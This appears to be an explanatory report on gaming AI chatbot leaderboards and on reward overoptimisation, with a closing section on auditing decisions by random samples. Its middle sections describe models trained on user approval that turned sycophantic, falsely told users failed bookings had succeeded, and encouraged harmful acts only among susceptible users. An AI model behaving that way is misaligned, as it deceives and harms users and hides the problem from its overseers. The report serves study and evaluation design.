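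Suppose 55 of 100 users prefer model B to model A, so B is ahead. A third model, C, then joins. The 45 users who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| B | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

A is now first, although most users still prefer B and nobody has changed their mind. If the site collected equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry would give the same order.

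The reversal happens because the users have different tastes. If they all had the same tastes apart from random error, as Bradley–Terry assumes, adding C would not change the order of A and B, given enough votes.

In a public set of about 100,000 past Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one family of models moved some of the others by up to four places. Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had been in 14,000 contests. Deleting the same number of votes at random also moved models, but it couldn't account for all of the changes.

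### Keeping the best of 27 scores

A company can also benefit from chance without influencing any votes. Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. A company could see how each variant scored, publish the best result and keep the others private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

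Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about two standard errors too high. That error is about 13 points with 3,000 votes per variant, and about 22 with 1,000, the fewest on which Arena will list a model. If neighbouring models in the ranking are three points apart, the chosen variant gains about four places in the first case and seven in the second.

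A buyer who picks the highest of 20 noisy scores makes the same error, but can see the other 19 and lower their estimate of the winner. Arena's users can't make that adjustment because they see only the score that the company chose to publish.

In practice the variants differ, so the winner is probably better than average as well as lucky. If the true differences were typically as large as the chance errors, the best of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would score about 18 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that helping companies find their best models is good.

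*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written partly by researchers who worked with Cohere, a company that competes on the site. The paper tested the effect of chance by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly objected that the identical copies' scores were consistent with each other, because their margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points each, and a gap of at least 17 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company that published only the higher-scoring copy would still rank above the four models that scored between the two.

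The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave increases of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this result depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how widely scores would vary. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said new votes would soon remove it. The simple calculation for equally good variants gives a similar 14 points.

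How soon the gain disappears depends on the number of new votes. If the site combines old and new votes, a model that starts with 3,000 test votes and a score 13 points too high will still be about eight points too high after 2,000 new votes. Reducing the excess to one point will take about 36,000 new votes in total. The error is therefore largest at launch, when a company is most likely to advertise its position.

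Llama 4 raised a separate problem, because the version that reached second place wasn't the one people could download. Meta had entered an experimental version of a model called Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version and tightened its rules. Even if the votes measured the experimental version perfectly, they were little help to someone deciding whether to use the downloadable one.

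Singh and colleagues also found that companies received very different amounts of data from the site. They estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models that anyone can download received 29.7% combined. Such data could help a company prepare for future contests because some questions recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

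To estimate the benefit of Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. The version trained without it won 23.5% of contests against a rival on a set of 500 Arena questions, and the version with 70% of its training data from Arena won 49.9%. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly differed. LMArena replied that another AI model had judged the contests, so the experiment didn't measure success with users. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any company can test as many variants as the site has room for.

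Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena stop companies from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private tests. For example, a limit of three variants would reduce the best score's expected error from 2.0 standard errors to about 0.85.

### Entering the same model twice

A company can give itself extra chances by publicly entering several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues proved that this can benefit a company with a reasonable but uncertain chance of first place, even under assumptions that favour the site, namely that users share the same tastes, vote honestly and behave exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts.

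They call the main reason the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy receives its own votes and so has its own random error, and the company needs only one copy to do well. For example, if two companies each enter one model and the models are equally good, each company has a 50% chance of coming first. If one company adds a copy of its model, its chance rises to two-thirds.

A worse model can also overtake a better one this way. Suppose a rival's model is really six points better, about one standard error with 3,000 votes per model. If the chance errors are independent, one copy of the weaker model will rank above it 24% of the time, but the best of five copies will about 55% of the time.

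Copies also change the competition for everyone else, which can help or hurt the company that enters them. Hays and colleagues proved that this "new competitor" effect is small when each pair has many votes. The lottery ticket effect also shrinks as votes accumulate, because chance errors get smaller.

You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed solution to companies entering copies of a model for extra chances at a high score, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, every model involved in the contradiction gets the lowest score among them. Suppose a company enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,200 and the second 1,215, both get 1,200. If the first scores 1,215 and the second 1,200, both keep their scores. Either way, the company's best score is the first copy's, so the second gives it no extra chance at a higher one.

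The company must commit to its ranking before it sees the scores, or it could rank first whichever copy happened to score higher. The method also doesn't cover private testing, because Hays and colleagues assume that every model a company enters becomes public.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. There were too many combinations to try them all, so they estimated each vote's influence, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. On Arena, deleting two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough.

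Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a related method on the same votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They had to delete five votes or reverse three to change the ranking. On MT-bench, a set of judgments about answers to prepared questions, they had to delete 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues also found MT-bench much more stable, and suggested this was because of its expert judges and carefully written questions.

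Another possible reason is that the lead was small. The 57,477 votes covered 64 models, so each model was in about 1,800 of them on average. For a model with that many votes, deleting a surprising defeat (one with a 10% chance, based on the scores) adds only about a third of a point. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are already within about a point of each other. They were effectively tied, but a reader couldn't tell that from the ranking.

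This instability doesn't mean that the voters were careless. Basketball results involve no voters, yet Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top-ranked team by deleting 24 of 109,892 results. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings based on human votes were no more or less stable overall than those based on AI judges.

Both studies looked for the most damaging changes they could find. In the tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall order. In a stricter test, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the models' margins of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, so a ranking that treated models with overlapping margins as tied would be considerably more stable.

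A leaderboard's operator could run this kind of check routinely. Huang and colleagues' method takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, and it identifies the votes responsible for changing the ranking so that staff can inspect them.

### Changing the votes, entrants or questions

A company could also change a ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which adding a few hundred votes changed the top of Arena's ranking. Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of manipulation using their set of past votes.

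| Manipulation | What it changes | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Which answers win votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Which models take part | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Which questions users ask | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both models and questions | 45 places |

Strategic voting means voting for whichever result helps a chosen model, even when the other answer is better. It includes votes between two other models, which can affect the chosen model's position just as votes on C and D affected A and B. With up to 10,000 added votes, about 10% of the total, 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten places. Many could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes.

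Strategic nomination means adding candidates to a ranking to raise a chosen one. It relies on the Borda effect that put A ahead of B. For each model they tried to raise, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model would help it most. One model rose from 19th place to fourth, but most gained between one and seven places.

A person can use strategic prompting without voting dishonestly. They ask questions in an area where the chosen model does well, then vote for the better answer each time. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added contests in Hungarian. Combining prompting with nomination produced the 45-place gain, but only nine models rose by more than ten places.

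The researchers used stored data because they considered it unethical to test their methods on the live site. For their main voting results, they assumed that the manipulator knows which models wrote the answers. They also added the votes directly to the calculation, so Arena's filters could not remove them.

The number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in the simulation might take about 500,000 there. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the simulated one.

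Luck may also explain part of the gains from prompting. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues chose the language in which it ranked highest, allowing languages with as few as 20 contests, and then added copies of those contests. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning any contest, and has 20 contests in each of 40 languages. In its luckiest language, it will win about 74% of them on average. Copies of those contests would have the same 74% win rate, whereas new questions in that language would probably bring it back towards 50%.

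Fleisig and colleagues suggest several defences, including one against strategic nomination that adapts a version of the Borda count giving one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. They cite research which found that strategic voting and nomination seemed much less effective in elections in Nauru, which uses this version, than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary one. In the simulation, the change reduced the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

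To counter strategic prompting, a site could group similar questions and give each group equal weight. Submitting many extra questions in Hungarian would then not give Hungarian more weight. But a few votes in a rarely used language would count as much as thousands in English. To counter strategic voting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters and looking for people whose votes consistently help the same model.

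### Length, formatting and tone

Honest votes can also reward qualities that matter little to a buyer. In 2024, Arena's staff wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, investigated by adding measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a single measure, d, the log-odds of A beating B become

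(a − b) + g × d.

For length, d is the difference between the lengths of the two answers divided by their combined length. It is therefore much larger for answers of 20 and 40 words than for answers of 500 and 520. The software estimates g, the effect of style on votes, at the same time as the models' scores.

Suppose a wordy model beats a concise one in 55% of votes, a log-odds of 0.20. If its extra length is estimated to add 0.25 to that figure, its log-odds after adjusting for length are −0.05. The wordy model would be expected to win only 49% of votes if the answers were equally long, so the concise model ranks higher after the adjustment.

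Li and colleagues adjusted the ranking for the length of responses and their use of headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

A follow-up by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used an AI model to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

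Those percentages may exaggerate the effect of tone, since better models could also be more cheerful. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and tone together, the estimated effect of length was more than five times as large as any other. Including tone in the adjustment still mattered for some models. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

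Both studies acknowledge that they can't completely separate style from quality. A good answer to a hard question may be long because it explains each step, so adjusting for length could penalise the model for that explanation. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of style more directly.

Whether to adjust the scores at all depends on what the buyer wants. A friendly tone is part of the service when a shop's chatbot greets customers, but it doesn't help an office's chatbot apply benefit rules correctly. The right adjustment can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena switched its web search leaderboard to unadjusted scores because style had different effects there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

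### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has changed many of its methods since the dispute with Singh and colleagues. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter that limits how often the most common questions count. The filter removes about 10% of votes. Arena also improved its method of giving less weight to pairs of models that meet often. In September 2025 it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

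These filters make crude vote manipulation harder, but they wouldn't stop a company from adding models or a group of users from asking many different questions in one language. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard that protected against strategic nomination or prompting.

Arena has also corrected biases that nobody intended. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into contests, then found that voters in those contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added both factors to its formula, much as Li and colleagues had added length.

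Buyers can now use separate leaderboards for fields such as law and medicine, or one for expert-level questions. These may reflect a buyer's needs better than the overall ranking, but they are based on fewer votes. The expert leaderboard covers 5.5% of questions, so its margins of error should be about four times as wide as those of the overall ranking.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. Arena has had to correct these measures too. One was meant to show how well an agent followed users' directions, but it counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit until Arena changed the measure in September 2026.

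Arena has tightened its rules on unreleased models but still allows private testing. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a company publish a model's score shortly before release only if the company confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. These rules address the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose tested and released versions differed. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

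Companies can still test several variants of a model on Arena, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. They can't stop the test of a model that is already public. If a privately tested model later goes on sale, Arena labels the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Readers can see from the label that the score may change, but not how many other variants the company tested.

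Arena could remove the score inflation caused by private testing by ignoring votes cast before a model's release, though scores for new models would then take longer to appear. It has recalculated scores from a later starting date at least once, in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from that month onwards, without giving a reason in its log.

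## What happens when systems are trained or tuned for approval

A company that tests several variants of a model on Arena can release whichever one voters like best. Developers also use people's ratings to train the model itself. Most of the gaming described so far required an employee, supplier or rival to act dishonestly, but a model can learn to game its ratings even if everyone involved is honest.

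### From a rating to a change in the model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings cover only a tiny share of the answers the model could give, so the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. For paired comparisons, the prediction usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, it predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first.

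The developer then gives the language model many prompts. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many rounds, the language model's answers may differ greatly from the ones people originally rated.

A simpler method, called best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

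These methods can fail when the reward model predicts people's ratings badly, because the language model then learns to write answers that score well but that people would dislike. They can fail even with perfect predictions if people prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. Collecting more ratings improves the predictions but doesn't change what people prefer.

### When the true score starts to fall

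In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the results. They then optimised GPT-3-generation language models against the smaller models' scores while recording the true reward.

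The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. The formulas for the true reward, R, use a distance, d. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling,

R = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d × (α − β × log d).

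R is zero before optimisation begins. A larger α increases the gain at any given distance, and a larger β makes the gain return to zero sooner. With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2, with reward measured in standard deviations. Choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.90, and choosing the best of 1,400 gains 1.25. Choosing the best of 60,000 gains only 1.16, although the reward model's score is the highest of the three. The researchers developed the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000.

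Normally distributed errors would only have slowed the rise, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that another mechanism, such as extremal Goodhart, was involved.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In this study the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, which helps only if the developer knows when to stop. The researchers could see when the true reward peaked because they could measure it, but a developer who has only the reward model's score sees that score keep rising.

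*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

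Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a quarter. Letting the model move further from its starting point helps until the distance, K, reaches about log M. Beyond that, the developer risks optimising the reward model's errors. The mathematics is similar for the buyer choosing among 20 systems, where each additional candidate improves the winner by less.

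Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. Their comparisons also came from a large reward model, so they have yet to test the formula on human preferences. In each of these studies, the true reward was another model's judgement, so none of them shows what happens when human raters prefer worse answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

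On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

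OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the release. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The account of 2 May is more detailed. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It believes the thumbs data probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports a test that removed only the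 thumbs data, so they don't show how much of the flattery that data caused.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the clicks, preferences and usage of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

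The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it used the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If the training worked, a model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should earn more of them in a test, even if its answers are no better.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its earlier account, the company promised to weight feedback heavily towards long-term satisfaction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document on the rollback that also describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

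### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI changed several things at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of user feedback by training models almost entirely on it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more answers like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

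In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

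Real users would rarely all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users reward harmful encouragement and 980 punish it. Encouraging everyone would lower the model's total reward, but encouraging only the 20 would raise it, and this holds however small the group is.

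Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

These experiments show what feedback training can produce, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad behaviour. They also described susceptible users in ways that implied gullibility, although they report that the result didn't depend on that cue. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

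### Flattery in real disputes

Experiments with people are better evidence of what users reward. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

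The researchers then asked 800 Americans to discuss a dispute from their own lives with an AI model. Half used a version that endorsed their actions, and half used one that didn't. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company comparing the two versions by user ratings would have released the flattering one.

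Nobody had established who was at fault in these disputes, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues addressed this in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had found them in the wrong. The flattering answers affected participants' judgement more in these experiments, whether or not participants believed a person had written them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

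The experiments did not include neutral answers, because participants often took neutrality as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The studies also measured what people intended and wrote, but did not track whether they repaired their relationships.

### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

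*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings that people gave during ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The data and the lead researcher came from Anthropic, though two of the four authors belong to other research groups. The researchers used software to find conversations that might lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI decide how to act in a matter that depended on their own values. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it had written romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

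Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

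Ratings did reflect some harm. When a conversation showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, partly because many of those signs were expressions of regret. But when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share was above average. A user who still believes the falsehood sees no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

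The comparison doesn't prove that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated safer answers to the same questions.

### Whether feedback is the source of flattery

Models might also flatter people without any feedback training, because they first learn from human writing, in which people often agree with each other. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about this. A 2023 study found sycophancy in models that had learned only from text, but another researcher couldn't reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. The paper compares 13 versions of models from before and after the later stages of training.

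The effect of training on sycophancy may depend on how sycophancy is defined. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which also follows sycophancy through training, tests how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and how far it protects the user's self-image. Only the first necessarily involves a factual mistake. A training method could make a model more protective of users' self-image without making it more likely to abandon a correct answer.

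Earlier research described in *Locating Sycophancy* offers some evidence that the data developers use to teach models human preferences rewards protecting the user's self-image. It also found that models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of the moral disputes it tested. Even if flattery begins in the text a model first learns from, training on such preference data does not discourage it.

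### Combining ratings with other signals

Defenders of user feedback can reply that no sensible developer would train on it alone. Users notice failures that a company's tests miss, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If other reward signals penalise false or harmful answers, a developer could in principle learn from users' complaints without rewarding flattery.

Anthropic's research gives this reply some support. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit risky behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. Choosing answers by these scores did not substantially change the share that were risky, although raw user ratings had favoured risky conversations. However, choosing the best of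 32 answers is much milder optimisation than choosing the best of 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did, and the AI model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

The GPT-4o update combined user ratings with other signals, so using several signals does not guarantee that a model won't flatter users. Their relative weight matters too. Suppose a correct but unwelcome answer scores 8 out of 10 for correctness and 6 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 35% of the total, the correct answer scores higher, with 7.3 against 7.05. If approval counts for 45%, the flattering answer does, with 7.35 against 7.1. Because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

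The other signals must also detect the particular harm that users reward. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the trained model from lying about bookings but not from talking users out of their trips. The filter often did not flag that behaviour as harmful, and users still rewarded it.

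A developer could avoid rewarding approval directly by having staff investigate conversations that users gave a thumbs-down, decide what the model should learn from them, and train it on corrected answers. But this would miss many flattering answers, because users tend to give those a thumbs-up.

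## Which measurement designs hold up

An organisation can keep using decision counts, approval rates and satisfaction scores if it checks them against a small amount of better evidence. That evidence comes mainly from an audit sample, a set of decisions drawn at random with known probability and compared with ground truth.

### Auditing a random sample

To audit a benefits system, an office draws a random sample of finished decisions and has experienced staff work out the right answer to each. If they find 40 mistakes in 400 decisions, the estimated error rate is 10%. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

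1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

For a given number of audited files, the margin of error is almost the same whether the system made 20,000 decisions or 20 million. Halving the margin requires auditing four times as many files. At 90 minutes per file, auditing 400 files takes 600 hours, or about four months of one person's time.

An office auditing its decisions should sample grants and refusals separately. Suppose it makes 9,000 grants, of which 4% are wrong, and 1,000 refusals, of which 25% are wrong. A simple random sample of 400 decisions would include only about 40 refusals, so the estimate of their error rate would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Auditing 200 grants and 200 refusals cuts that margin to six points. The office has to weight each result by the number of decisions it represents. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25%, or 6.1%,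 whereas pooling the 400 files without weights would give 14.5%.

American states have used random audits to check unemployment insurance decisions for more than 20 years. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, states draw random samples of payments and refusals every week, and investigators reconstruct each claim from information they verify themselves. Most states audit 480 payments a year and 150 of each of three kinds of refusal. For the 2024 report, states sampled about 47,700 cases and completed about 98% of the audits.

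Samples of 150 give only rough figures. In a U.S. Department of Labor example report for a placeholder state, two kinds of refusal have error rates of about 12%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The third kind has a rate of 0.76%, apparently one error in 131 files, plus or minus 1.48 points. That range includes negative error rates because the usual formula works badly when there are so few errors. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.2%.

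The audits covered only payments until August 2001, so for 13 years they could not show how often states wrongly refused people. The first national report on refusals found error rates of 14.7%, 7.6% and 11.8% for the three kinds of refusal, according to NELP (2015), an American workers' advocacy group. NELP estimated that states wrongly denied $1.03 billion in benefits in 2002, while the department attributed $888 million a year in overpayments to fraud by workers. The payment audits alone would have made overpayment look like the system's main fault.

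More recently, NELP calculated from the department's data that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper over a ten-year period. Not everyone who was improperly refused lost money. Investigators check only the reason the state gave for refusing a claim, and the department counts a refusal as improper if that reason was wrong, even when the person turns out to be ineligible for another reason.

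### Who does the auditing

Organisations can game audits, especially if they benefit from a low error rate. American states check the accuracy of their own decisions on food aid (SNAP), and the federal government used to pay bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved error rates. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that between 2008 and 2013 several states biased these checks on a consultant's advice and collected bonuses they hadn't earned. The consultant agreed to pay $751,571 to settle the case.

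According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Wisconsin agreed to pay nearly $7 million and admitted using the consultant to review cases in which its own staff had found errors. Virginia settled a similar Justice Department case for $7.1 million and admitted hiring the same firm to reduce its error rate.

The practice may have changed which states appeared best run. Agri-Pulse reported that eight states had error rates of 1.16% or less in 2014, when the national rate was 3.66%, and that the consulting firm's website listed seven of the eight as clients. Being a client doesn't prove that a state falsified its rate. In 2015, the agriculture secretary was still citing the low national rate as an achievement.

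Reviewing only the reported errors biases an audit even if every correction is right. Suppose 40 of 400 decisions are wrong. The auditors find 20 of these, miss the other 20, and mistakenly mark 20 correct decisions as errors. Their mistakes cancel out, so they report the true rate of 10%. If a consultant then re-examines only the 40 reported errors, she will rightly remove 20, and the reported rate will fall to 5%. Rechecking a random sample of all 400 decisions would avoid this.

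Someone other than the supplier should draw the sample, after the decisions are final, so that the supplier can't take extra care over the files that auditors will see. The unemployment programme also restricts later changes. The U.S. Department of Labor barred states from closing or reopening audited cases after 21 November 2025 until they had confirmed that their data were accurate. The department's *UIPL 11-24* lets it decline to publish the figures of a state that breaks the rules on sampling or completing cases.

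### Correcting a cheap measure

An office can combine a few hundred audits with a low-cost proxy that covers every case. Suppose software that checks decisions marks 14% of 20,000 unaudited decisions as wrong. Auditors examine another 400 and find 40 errors. The software marked 32 of those errors and 20 of the 360 correct decisions. It therefore marked 13% of the audited decisions as wrong, when 10% were. The office subtracts this three-point difference from 14% and estimates an error rate of 11%. The margin of error is 2.6 points, slightly smaller than the 2.9 points from the audit alone.

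Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general version,

estimate = λ × P + (T − λ × p),

where P is the proxy's average on the unaudited cases, p is its average on the audited ones, and T is the average of the correct answers on the audited ones. The simple version sets λ at 1, and setting it at 0 ignores the proxy. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. In the example the best λ is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 10.6% with a margin of 2.2 points. Getting that margin without the software would take about 700 audits.

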